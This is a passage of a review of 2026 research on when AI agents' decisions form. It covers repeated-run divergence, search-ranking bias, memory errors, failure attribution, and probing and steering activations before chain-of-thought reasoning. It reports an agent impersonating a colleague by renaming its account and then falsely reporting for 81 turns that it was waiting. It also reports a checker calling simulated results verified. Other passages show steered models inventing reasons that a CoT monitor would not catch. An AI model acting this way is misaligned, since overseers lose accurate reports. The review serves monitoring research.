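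This doesn't prove that token 94 decided the outcome. Bjarnason and colleagues did not restart the runs from that point, and the failed run might still have succeeded, since it had found the right file.

Agents can word their reasoning differently and still take the same action, so other researchers compare tool calls. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) gave four models 200 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several documents, and ran each question ten times. The agents could search, retrieve a document or give an answer. By the second step, Llama 3.1 70B's runs had diverged on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. Llama was correct 71.7% of the time on questions where its runs diverged this early and 85.8% on the others. Mehta concludes that the first search query largely determines the trajectory.

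The difference in accuracy may come from question difficulty, since hard questions can produce both varied searches and wrong answers. Agreement between runs at step 2 barely predicted whether the majority answer would be correct, with an AUC of 0.49 for Llama, 0.50 for GPT-5, 0.58 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.60 for Claude. The first divergence therefore doesn't necessarily decide the outcome.

Combining several runs helps little when they share a mistake. Taking the majority answer of three runs raised accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed worked better for three of the models, which were then correct 87% to 88% of the time but answered only 54% to 62% of the questions. On 5.5% to 10% of questions, depending on the model, the ten runs followed no more than two different action sequences and the majority answer was wrong. Mehta attributes such errors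 to an early wrong action that commits the agent to an incorrect trajectory, but a gap in the model's knowledge could produce the same pattern. In either case, comparing repeated runs can reveal a decision only where the runs differ, so it would miss a bad first search made in every run.

Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, studied agents that use tools such as calendars, email and contact lists. Six models attempted 19 tasks ten times each. When runs of the same task diverged, they first did so within the first two steps 60% of the time. But the tasks were short, and even those classed as hard took three tool calls on average, so the first two steps often made up most of the run.

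Yagubyan's more informative result is that agents mostly called the same tools in the same order from run to run but gave them different arguments, such as search terms or dates. Tasks on which the order of tools was stable had a success rate of 90.2%, against 61.2% for the rest, while variation in arguments had no detectable relation to success. Arguments may matter more on other tasks. The two Django runs called the same tool and differed only in the path they searched, and the right and wrong payments to the plumber differ only in the account number.

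### Drift later in the run

Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, found evidence against an early split between successful and failed runs. Lee used data from Toolathlon, a benchmark in which 22 models attempted 108 tasks three times each, using applications such as calendars, spreadsheets and online shops. Lee compared successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task, so neither the model's ability nor the task's difficulty could explain the difference in outcome.

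For each task, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of the successful runs, leaving out runs by models from the same family as the one under study. If T is the set of tools a run has called and C is this list, the run's adherence is

A = |T ∩ C| / |T ∪ C|

Suppose the list contains a mail search, a file reader and a spreadsheet, and a run calls the mail search, the file reader and a browser. The list and the run share two of the four tools, so A = 0.5.

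Measured over the whole run, adherence was on average 0.06 higher in successful runs than in failed ones. The difference was indistinguishable from zero halfway through and became statistically significant only at the three-quarter mark. The first tool call did not predict success. Lee therefore describes these failures as gradual drift, in which one unusual call makes the next more likely.

However, the measure records only the names of tools, not their arguments, so a good first search and a bad one count as identical. Early in a run, the agent has also called few tools, so there is little room for a difference. An agent could therefore retrieve the wrong document in its first step but not call different tools until much later, when it tries to use that document. In Shen and colleagues' restarts of coding agents, the largest drop in the chance of success usually came early.

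Lee also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at the three-quarter mark would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. This estimate is calculated from existing runs, and Lee leaves the experiment to future work.

### When repeated runs come to resemble each other

Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, looked for signs inside the network that an agent's behaviour has settled. They ran Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 HotpotQA questions and recorded its activations at the last token it wrote in each step. For two runs with activations v and w, they calculated the cosine similarity:

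cos(v, w) = (v · w) / (|v| |w|)

It equals 1 when the two sets of activations point in the same direction. Mehta and Datta averaged it over all pairs of runs on a question and treated a high average as a sign of what they call representational commitment. They then compared this average with how much the runs varied in length, measured as the standard deviation of the number of steps divided by the mean.

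At step 4, in a middle layer, the correlation was −0.35, meaning that questions with more similar activations had runs of more similar length. This relation did not appear at the first two steps. Mehta and Datta found the step 4 result by testing 55 combinations of step and layer, but it held after correction for the number of tests. The negative correlation also appeared in two other models and on a second benchmark.

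The main analysis compares separate runs that all start from the question. It does not restart any of them at step 4, so representational commitment does not show that a run's outcome is fixed.

The similarity of the retrieved text predicted variation in run length better than the activations did. Mehta and Datta compared the text that runs had retrieved in their first three steps, giving more weight to rare words. The more similar the text, the less run length varied (correlation −0.63). When they controlled for this similarity, the relation between activations and variation disappeared (0.09, not significant). When they controlled only for which documents the runs had retrieved, most of the relation remained (−0.31).

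Much of the apparent commitment inside the network therefore reflects the runs having read the same text. The activations still matter, since text can influence the agent's next action only through them. But to predict whether runs will behave alike, an operator can compare what they retrieved, which requires no access to the network.

Stable behaviour did not indicate correct answers. Average similarity was 0.90 on questions that Llama usually answered correctly and 0.93 on those where it mostly repeated the same wrong answer, a difference that was not statistically significant. The correlation between activations and run length held only on easy questions, where it was −0.57, compared with −0.02 on hard ones.

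Mehta and Datta also tried to make the agent settle by adding an instruction at step 3 to commit to a reasoning strategy. In control runs, they added neutral text of the same length instead. Run length varied 28% less with the instruction than with the neutral text. It varied 15% less than with the unmodified agent, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy did not improve in either comparison.

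### The order of search results

If retrieved text accounts for so much of an agent's behaviour, the ranking of search results should matter. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested this by swapping two results and keeping the rest of the page the same. They wrote small collections of documents about invented people and events, so no model could answer from memory. One question was who directed the Stellenbrook Symposium in 2003. The correct answer was Ines Ashdown, but some documents gave the name Maren Morrow.

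The first results page always contained one document for each name and one irrelevant document, with either the correct or the wrong document first. Each agent had three tool calls, enough to search once and open both relevant documents. In a separate comparison, the researchers gave the models the full text of all the relevant documents at the start, with no searching. The table also includes a later experiment in which the user suggested a wrong answer. All figures are in percentage points.

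| Model | Rise in wrong answers when the wrong document comes first, agent searches | Same, all evidence supplied | Loss of accuracy after a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.3 | 0.5 | 15.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 16.5 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.0 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.6 (uncertain) | 0.0 | Excluded |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.0 | −1.0 | 43.5 |
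| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.5 | 0.0 | 42.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.5 | 7.5 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5 | 7.6 | 0.0 | 21.2 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 66.0 | 0.5 | 21.5 |

Order had a clear effect on nine of the ten models when they searched. For the tenth, Fable 5, too many responses were missing to establish even the direction of the effect. When the models received all the evidence, order had a detectable effect only on Qwen3-Next.

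The comparison does not isolate searching as the cause. The full evidence had three documents for the correct answer and two for the wrong one, so a model given all five could follow the majority. An agent that opened one document of each kind had much less evidence. Several agents also often declined to choose, which Xiao and Yu did not count as a wrong answer. GLM-5 declined in 89% of its searching trials.

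Opus 5 made its errors when choosing what to read, while MiniMax M2.5 made most of its errors after reading both documents. When the wrong document came first, Opus 5 opened the correct one in only 58 of 200 trials. It never gave the wrong name in those trials, but did so in 43% of the trials where it left the correct document unopened. MiniMax opened the correct document in 181 trials and still gave the wrong name in 66% of them.

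A user's guess can similarly affect what an agent finds. In the later experiment, the user named a wrong candidate, admitted to being unsure and asked the agent to check. GPT-5.6 Luna's searches returned evidence for the correct answer in 76% of trials without this suggestion and in 20.5% with it. The share of its queries that contained the suggested name rose from 14% to 79%, and the keyword search returned matching documents. Each query looks like an honest attempt to check the user's guess, but together they make the agent less likely to find evidence against it.

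Qwen3-Next's searches still returned that evidence in 66% of trials, but the model opened any of it in only 25.5%, down from 58% without the suggestion. The larger Claude models tested showed no detectable loss of accuracy. An agent's earlier work in a run can also narrow its search. Most of the agents were less likely to change strategy after a series of dead ends than after an equally long neutral history.

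Telling agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis raised Luna's accuracy by 30 percentage points. The same instruction made MiniMax open such evidence more often but lowered its accuracy by 10.5 points. A monitor that only checks whether an agent has opened opposing evidence would count MiniMax's change as an improvement.

### What a search log omits

Suppose an investigator reviews a run in which Opus 5 named the wrong director. If the log lists only queries and opened documents, the investigator sees a sensible search, a relevant document and an answer that matches it. The investigator needs the full results page to learn that the correct document ranked one place lower. Even that page leaves out documents that ranked below the cut-off.

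*Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent over about six months to DeepResearchGym, a search service for research. In about 92% of sessions, the agent asked for one, five or ten results per query, and it varied the number in fewer than 2% of sessions. An agent that asks for five results won't see the document ranked sixth unless another query returns it.

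Agents seldom broadened their searches. Ning and colleagues used a language model to classify the change from each query to the next in a large sample of sessions. About 9% of changes made the query broader, 22% made it narrower, 37% moved to a different aspect of the topic, and 32% repeated nearly the same query. An agent that starts with too narrow an assumption will therefore often keep searching within it.

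On average, 54% of the new words in a query had appeared in text that the service returned earlier in the session. This is consistent with retrieved text guiding the next query but doesn't prove it, because the agent may have already known those words, and relevant pages are likely to contain them anyway.

The service had logged the queries but not the documents it returned, so Ning and colleagues had to reconstruct the results by sending the queries again. This worked because DeepResearchGym searches a fixed copy of the web. On live websites and mailboxes, the same query may return something different a week later. The logs also lacked prompts, agent memory, and any record of which results the agents used or whether they succeeded. To find a decision that depended on retrieval, an investigator needs the ranked results the agent received, including those it ignored.

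### Plans written at the start

In *From Plan to Action*, Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026) examined how a written plan affects coding agents, using 21,120 runs with four models and eight variations of a plan. A standard plan helped the agents solve more problems, and periodic reminders reduced departures from it. Agents performed worse with a poor plan than with none. Without a plan, they fell back on routines from their training, which were often incomplete.

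These plans came from instructions, so the results show how a plan steers an agent but not how well agents make their own plans. A monitor that checks whether each action follows the plan will not flag an agent that faithfully carries out a bad plan.

An agent can also settle on a reading of the task without writing a plan. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) compared versions of tasks in which an ambiguous request came before its clarification with versions in which the clarification came first. Both models tested succeeded less often when the ambiguous request came first, although they ended up with equivalent information. The paper treats this as only an initial sign of path dependence, because models may also weight text differently depending on how recent it is.

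The problem was worst in coding. Later functions may rely on an early assumption, and then correcting the original line is not enough, whereas in an essay the agent may only need to rewrite a sentence.

### Memory from earlier runs

Some agents store lessons from one run and read them in later ones, so a decision can begin in a run that ended weeks earlier. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) distinguishes two ways an error can persist. The error propagates when a faulty rule in memory affects later behaviour, and it reproduces when the agent draws a new rule from that behaviour and stores the error again.

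Suppose the bill-paying agent has stored the rule that the newest account details are always correct. It follows the rule next month, nobody complains right away, and it records the payment as another success. The rule now seems better supported, although the agent has learned nothing new. *More Memory, Worse Agents* proposes keeping the records of past runs but not the rules. The agent would draw lessons from the records for each task and discard the lessons afterwards.

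Agents can misjudge which runs are worth learning from. *Lessons from Luck* (2026), a study of whether such lessons carry chance results into later decisions, cites earlier work in which agents scored their own past runs. The agents overrated runs that had gone wrong and then reused those runs. Records of real successes can mislead agents too. According to *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, agents strongly tend to follow past successes, and stored runs can cause errors when the new situation differs slightly.

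*When Errors Become Memories* (2026) describes a way to trace such influence. The researchers insert an error and later check whether it is still in the agent's memory, whether it appears in ordinary responses, and whether the agent reveals it when asked directly. They also measure whether the error changes which responses the model prefers to generate, which may reveal an influence that no response states. A monitor that sees only the current run may find the stored rule in the context, but it can't tell whether the rule came from good evidence or a lucky guess.

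### Finding the step that caused a failure

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to a different colleague. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply. The earlier name change and the message to the wrong person caused the long delay at the end of the log.

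Failure attribution is the task of finding the step responsible for a failed run, but researchers define that step differently. In Who&When, a public collection of failed runs, human annotators marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest fault whose effects carried through to the failure. They used Claude to annotate 95 failed multi-agent runs, 88 of them from Who&When.

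In the Who&When runs, the fault entered a median of 18% of the way through. It entered at the human-labelled step in 40 runs, before it in 37 and after it in 11. When the fault entered before the labelled step, the plan or an initial list of facts usually already contained the wrong assumption, and the labelled step only applied it.

In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7. In one case, an agent checking the work noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the results as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the belief behind it.

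This also limits how much it helps to return to an earlier point and try again. In Claude's assessment, restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed it again.

Wang and colleagues did not have people check these annotations, and they did not test whether any of the proposed remedies would have worked. They also studied only failed runs. Agents in successful runs may ignore contrary evidence just as often, so the figures don't show how strongly ignoring it predicts failure.

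Some failures had no responsible agent. In 26 of the 58 Who&When runs by Magentic-One, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of the 25. An attribution method that matched these labels would score well on these runs without identifying what had produced the answer.

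Automatically identifying the step that caused a failure is difficult even with sound labels. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) notes that language models can be unreliable judges of long runs, as Shen and colleagues also found, and that step labels are expensive and often ambiguous. In *ReCast*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raw activations only weakly separated the steps that caused failures from other steps, so they trained a further network to bring out the difference.

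Other methods change a step and test how this affects the outcome. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) resamples a step from the same agent and measures how far the distribution of outcomes shifts. The paper validates this method on artificial cases with a known cause. *CausalFlow* (2026) edits a step, looking for the smallest change that turns the failure into a success.

The two methods can identify different steps. Suppose the bill-paying agent's first search returned only the forged notice. Correcting the account number in the last step, the transfer request, would fix the run. If that step were resampled, the agent would probably write the forged number again, because the genuine one is not in its context. Resampling the first search could change the outcome, since another query might find the genuine invoice.

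## Choices readable in activations before the reasoning starts

Reruns and edits test text that the agent has already read or written, but researchers can also record the network's activations before the agent starts its reasoning. By then, the bill-paying agent's network has processed the whole context, including both account numbers. Researchers can check whether the activations predict which account the agent will pay. If they do, a monitor could hold the payment without waiting for the reasoning. Accurate predictions wouldn't prove that the agent had already chosen, and studies from 2026 disagree about how often agents have chosen by that point.

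### Building a probe from two averages

The simplest probe is the difference between two average activations. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, built one for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", so the colon was the last token before the chain of thought. For 500 training questions, they recorded the activations at the colon, let the model reason and answer, and grouped the recordings by its answer.

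At any one layer of the network, the activations for a question form a long list of numbers, x. Cox and colleagues averaged these lists over the questions the model answered "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted:

w = μ(yes) − μ(no)

Each new question's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and w, and a higher score predicts "yes". The AUC comes from 500 questions left out of the averages.

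Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the activations before the reasoning average (3, 1) in runs that later pay the account ending in 72, and (1, 2) in runs that pay the account ending in 11. Subtracting the second average from the first gives w = (2, −1). A new run's score is the cosine similarity between its activations and w. A run with activations (4, 1) scores 0.76, which predicts a payment to the wrong account, the one ending in 72. A run with activations (1, 3) scores −0.14.

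The labels in this method record what the model went on to do. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) instead describes a probe that predicts whether a task needs a tool, which may differ from whether the model will call one. That paper's method uses the prediction to correct the model by starting its response with a sentence that steers it towards a direct answer or a tool call.

### Pushing the activations along the direction

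To test whether w matters to the outcome, researchers steer along it, adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model runs:

x′ = x + αw

The size of α sets the strength of the push, and its sign sets the direction. In the example with two numbers, setting α = 1 moves the activations from (1, 3) to (3, 2) and raises the score from −0.14 to 0.50.

A push strong enough to leave the model guessing would change about half of its yes-or-no answers, so Cox and colleagues compared w with random vectors of the same length at right angles to it. The changes caused by w count as evidence about w only to the extent that they outnumber those caused by the random vectors.

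In the main steering experiments on reasoning, the researchers calculated the direction from activations before the CoT but kept adding it while the model wrote the CoT and the answer. A changed answer therefore shows that the direction has an effect at some point, but not that the activations before the CoT had already fixed the outcome, or that the model normally uses this direction to choose.

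### Tool calls decoded before the reasoning

*Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) applied both methods to a choice that agents make at every step, whether to call a tool. It tested two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks, When2Call and BFCL. Each example contains a user's request and a list of tools, and sometimes none of the tools fits the request.

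A linear probe applied just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUC was above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and benchmark, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC had dropped by the time the model was about 5% of the way through its reasoning, but returned to nearly 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probe's prediction before the reasoning matched its prediction at the end. In the other cases, either the early prediction was wrong or the reasoning changed the choice.

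Esakkiraja and colleagues steered the model using the difference of means. On 100 new examples for each direction, they tried to suppress calls the model would have made or induce calls it would not have made. The table shows how often they succeeded at the highest steering strength with chain of thought on.

| Model and benchmark | Calls suppressed | Calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
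| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering changed between 7% and 79% of decisions overall, according to the paper's abstract. A vector of similar size from an unrelated true-or-false task changed none, so the effect depends on the vector's direction. On When2Call, the probe predicted GLM's choices well, but steering did not change most of them.

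Steering Qwen3-4B worked better with the CoT on than off. On When2Call, it induced tool calls in 62% of cases with a CoT and 29% without one. If the choice were complete before the reasoning started, we would not expect the reasoning to make it easier to change. Steering may work better with a CoT because the added vector has hundreds more tokens to act on, and each altered token affects later ones.

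### Reasons for a choice that steering imposed

In one example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it could not play music and told the user so. When steered toward tool calls, its CoT still noted that the request was about music, but concluded that the right action was to set the volume to 100. In another example, a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton. The model normally searched for one immediately. When it was steered away from tool calls, its CoT questioned whether the city's name needed a state, and the model wrote almost three times as much and asked the user for details.

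Esakkiraja and colleagues had two language models judge how the steered responses differed from the originals. When steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call, both judges agreed on the category for 58 responses. In 53 of these, the model justified the call by inventing a fact, a default value or a user's wish. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. When steering instead suppressed calls, the judges agreed on 27 changed decisions. Of these, 18 showed much longer deliberation, and only seven gave a fluent argument with no sign of conflict.

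The high rate of invention is partly due to the task. If no tool fits a request, or the user has left out a required detail, the model has to make something up to justify a call. The experiment also doesn't show whether the vector determined the call and the model then justified it in the CoT, or whether the vector distorted the CoT, which then led to the call. Either way, a CoT monitor would see a plausible reason that leaves out the actual cause. But the cause here was an outside change to the activations, which does not happen in ordinary use.

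### Answers that do not need their reasoning

Cox and colleagues studied answers to questions instead of tool calls, in five models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These models follow instructions but lack the extra training that reasoning models receive. In four separate tasks, the models judged whether a sentence contained an anachronism, whether a conclusion followed from premises, whether an action was socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport was plausible.

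For 50 correct answers per model and task, the researchers also replaced the CoT with three dots, or with a version that GPT-5 had edited to imply the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Task | AUC before the CoT | Answers changed, CoT removed | Answers changed, misleading CoT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.988 to 1.000 | 2% to 14% | 52% to 78% |
| Logical deduction | 0.688 to 0.878 | 0% to 20% | 18% to 40% |
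| Social norms | 0.993 to 0.998 | 0% to 2% | 10% to 38% |
| Sport | 0.808 to 0.961 | 10% to 52% | 16% to 54% |

These AUCs come from the best layer for each model and task, which makes them slightly optimistic. The probes did worst on logical deduction, where some models also depended most on a CoT. Gemma 2 9B, for example, answered 65.4% of those questions correctly without a CoT and 89.6% with one.

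Cox and colleagues take the results with the CoT removed as evidence that the models had usually formed their answers beforehand. But an answer that stays the same without the CoT shows only that the model didn't need the CoT, not when it formed the answer. On logical deduction, removing the CoT changed none of Qwen 2.5 3B's 50 answers, yet the probe at the colon could hardly predict them before the reasoning began, with an AUC of only 0.69. The model could apparently find the answers without written reasoning, but it may have computed them only when the prompt finally asked for them.

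In every combination of model and task, steering along w changed answers more often than steering along the random vectors. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which the random vectors affected least. A language model then reviewed the reasoning behind the wrong answers that steering produced and found two failures the researchers had predicted.

The first is confabulation, in which the model invents a premise and the answer follows from it. In one case, the model supported an implausible sentence by describing Lionel Messi as a basketball player in its CoT. In another, the model was told that Mel had finished above Ada in a golf tournament, but it reversed the order to conclude that Ada had won.

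The other is non-entailment, in which the premises are true but the conclusion does not follow. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then judged a statement saying the same thing to be implausible. A CoT monitor could catch this contradiction from the text alone, but to catch a confabulation it has to check whether the premises are true.

In a random sample of 200 classified steered responses, the judge labelled 108 as having both false premises and a conclusion that did not follow, 47 as confabulation, 40 as non-entailment and 5 as sound. When it judged the same sample again, 81.5% of the labels matched. Responses with both faults became more common as the steering grew stronger, so some of them probably reflect a general loss of coherence.

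In cases of non-entailment, where the reasoning stays correct but the answer changes, the vector may have changed the answer directly, because Cox and colleagues were still adding it when the model wrote its answer. These cases therefore may not show that the answer bypasses the text. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a further test that stops adding the vector before the final phrase. They also doubt that the direction w represents an answer as such. When they converted it into words, the top results on the anachronism task included general concepts such as "impossible".

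They repeated the experiments on one reasoning model, GPT-OSS-20B. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms, and steering changed barely more answers than random vectors did. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues found that the same model's tool calls were highly predictable before it started reasoning. The type of choice therefore seems to matter as well as the type of model. The prompt often makes it obvious whether a suitable tool exists, but the model has to work out the answer to a logical puzzle.

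### Tool calls without any reasoning

When a model acts without a CoT, the activations at the last token of the prompt produce the first token of the action. If a tool call always begins with a special marker, the choice to call a tool must be present in those activations. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies this case in Qwen3-8B with its CoT off.

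The researchers wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in a single verb. They kept only the pairs where the model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it, and averaged the difference in activations at layer 24 over 300 pairs. In a separate set of prompts, adding this average difference to the activations for "discuss" prompts made the model call a tool every time, and subtracting it from those for "write" prompts stopped every call.

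The same vector had a weaker effect in realistic runs. On a customer-service benchmark with thousands of tokens of context and 16 to 43 tools, subtracting it suppressed 36.7% of calls, and adding it induced calls in 70.0% of turns where the model would have replied in text. A random vector of the same size suppressed 1.5% of calls and induced none.

Much of the choice came from the operator's part of the prompt. With the usual instructions, tool descriptions and format template, a neutral request led to a tool call with probability 0.85. Without the format template, calls nearly disappeared. Verbs such as "discuss" activated features that suppressed this default, while verbs such as "write" mostly left it unchanged. Changing the template may therefore change how readily an agent acts, even if users' requests stay the same.

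### A decision that appears at the end of the reasoning

*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) reports a case where reasoning seems to form the decision. An assistant follows a group conversation and must choose at each point whether to speak, for example to correct an error. Speaking is right at only about 13% of the points. The researchers compared Qwen3-8B using chain-of-thought reasoning with a version fine-tuned to give its decision immediately.

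For the fine-tuned version, a probe at the end of the prompt predicted the decision with an AUC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a classifier given only the words of the conversation. For the version that reasoned, the probe's AUC was 0.664 before the reasoning started, barely above the 0.631 for the words alone. It stayed between 0.64 and 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning and then rose to 0.976 at the end.

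The two versions differ in training as well as in reasoning. Comparing the same weights with the CoT on and off was not practical, because the original model spoke at almost every opportunity when its CoT was off. The comparison therefore shows the probe results for each kind of agent but does not measure the effect of switching the CoT on.

A probe can score well just by picking up differences between prompts, so the comparison with a text classifier is an important control. Mendi and Bent also compared examples only within the same type of conversation, because many of the examples where silence was right came from a different source, which a probe could have learned to recognise. They chose the layer without using the test data. Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only comparison, so part of their high early score may come from simple prompt features, such as an empty list of tools.

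Before the reasoning, the activations did contain information about the situation. A probe could identify which of five kinds of contribution the conversation called for with about 50% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. By the end of the reasoning, the probe's accuracy had fallen to about 33%. Mendi and Bent suggest that the model first represents the kind of problem it faces and then uses the reasoning to work out what to do.

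Their main result comes from short, reconstructed conversations. In complete conversations, the activations held a modest early signal of the decision that the words alone did not explain, but the decision was much easier to read after the reasoning. The measurements along the CoT cover only 196 examples and four positions, so they can't show exactly where the decision started to become easier to read.

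### The final answer or the next name

A probe can also score high by detecting the word the agent is about to write rather than the choice it will make. Suppose the bill-paying agent is about to write, "The invoice gives the account ending in 11, but a newer message gives 72." Just before it writes "11", its activations must contain the information needed to produce that number. A probe that reads "11" at this point may be detecting only the next word, and the agent may go on to pay the account ending in 72.

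Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this by training two probes of the same kind at the same positions. One learned to predict the candidate the model would name next, and the other its final answer. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5-4B solved artificial puzzles with several candidates and wrote out its reasoning. They examined the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, or distractor, using only cases where it had not yet named the right one.

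At these 353 positions, the first probe identified the next name with 0.966 accuracy. The second identified the final answer with 0.221 accuracy, close to the 0.186 expected from guessing. Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern, with 0.867 for the next name and 0.240 for the final answer. The final-answer probe became accurate just before the model wrote that answer in its conclusion, rising from 0.182 sixteen tokens before to 0.393 four tokens before and 0.857 one token before.

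To compare the two targets fairly, Han and colleagues subtracted what guessing would achieve. With K candidates, a guess at the final answer is right 1/K of the time. The next name is always a wrong candidate here, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the right one would succeed 1/(K − 1) of the time. The difference is

Δ = [Acc(next) − E(1/(K − 1))] − [Acc(final) − E(1/K)]

where E is the average over puzzles. For Qwen3.5-4B, this gives (0.966 − 0.234) − (0.221 − 0.186), or about 0.70.

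The probe's low score for the final answer doesn't prove that the information was absent from the activations. The researchers tested the probe by adding an artificial signal for the answer to the activations. With the signal at a tenth of its full strength, the probe's accuracy rose to 0.317, so it could detect a signal of that form, but the model might encode its answer differently. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) warns that a flexible probe can memorise its training labels, which is a risk with larger probes. When Han and colleagues trained larger probes on activations from before the reasoning, accuracy rose to 0.959 on the training examples but stayed near chance on new ones.

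In an exploratory test, they also swapped activations within a run, replacing those just before one name with those from just before another. The next name changed to match in 70% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, about the same as with no swap. Their attempt to steer the final answer failed its own check, changing none of 400 answers, so they draw no conclusion from it about what causes the answer.

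The pattern reversed on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. With CoT on, probes could read both the final answer and the next option letter from Qwen3-8B's activations, but the final answer was much easier to read. Across 467 questions, at positions where the two targets differed, the probe for the final answer scored 0.628 above its baseline at one layer, compared with 0.230 for the next option letter. Even before the reasoning had mentioned any option letter, the probe for the final answer scored 0.402 above its baseline. On the 102 questions that the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time, so it was predicting the model's answer and not simply the correct one.

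The two experiments used different tasks, positions, probes and reasoning modes. Han and colleagues tried to separate these factors, but some of the probes did not train properly, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. The final answer is also an easier target for a probe because it stays the same throughout a run, while the next letter keeps changing.

This problem is greatest just before an action and should be smaller at the last token before a chain of thought, because reasoning seldom opens by naming the answer. Mendi and Bent measured their AUC of 0.976 at the end of the reasoning, when the decision was about to be written, so we can't tell from it how much earlier the decision had formed.

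### How far ahead the activations reach

The evidence suggests that agents plan much less than a whole run before their first word, which makes them harder to probe. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 12 kinds of task to predict the final answer, the next few tokens and the total length of the reasoning.

One task was to say whether a digit occurred an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The whole sequence was in the prompt, but the probe for the answer stayed at chance for nearly all of the reasoning. In a model trained on these tasks, the probe gave the right answer a probability of 0.51 after the model had counted the second-to-last digit and 0.97 after the last one. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes found a signal near the start of the reasoning, but answers taken from this signal were less accurate than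 the model's answers without CoT. Xu and colleagues describe the signal as a rough impression, not a plan worked out in advance.

The probes predicted the next two tokens fairly well and later ones less well. They generally could not predict the length of the reasoning. The apparent exceptions were tasks such as counting digits, where longer inputs lead to longer reasoning, so a probe only needs to detect the length of the input.

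These results fit Korbak and colleagues' argument that a model has to write out long chains of dependent steps. If the bill-paying agent had to reconcile fifty invoices before it could determine whom to pay, a probe applied before the reasoning would probably find little sign of its choice. Choosing between two account numbers is much more like the simple judgements that probes can read early.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two conditions for planning. The model must have an internal representation that causes it to write a particular later word, and that representation must also shape the words leading up to it so that the later word fits. Showing that a probe can predict a later word from the model's activations is not enough. In the paper's example, a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its later tokens, even though the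 task requires no plan.

A simple case is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To write "an" instead of "a", it needs to have the noun ready. In Qwen-3 14B, Hanna and Ameisen found features that represented "accountant" before the article appeared. Switching them off made the model worse at choosing "an". Smaller models had weaker versions of the same mechanism and often chose the wrong article.

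That plan covers two words. When the models completed rhyming couplets, they often identified the rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom shaped the line to lead up to it. An earlier study, which Hanna and Ameisen cite, found such planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a first line about grabbing a carrot, that model represented "rabbit" in advance and wrote a line ending with it. Planning therefore varies between models, and results from small open models may underestimate it in larger ones.

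Activations can also hold some information about an agent's later actions. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B move through a grid to a goal, one square at a time. They could partly decode its position, the goal's location and sequences of coming moves from its activations. The activations held more about the layout and later moves before the reasoning, and more about the next move after it.

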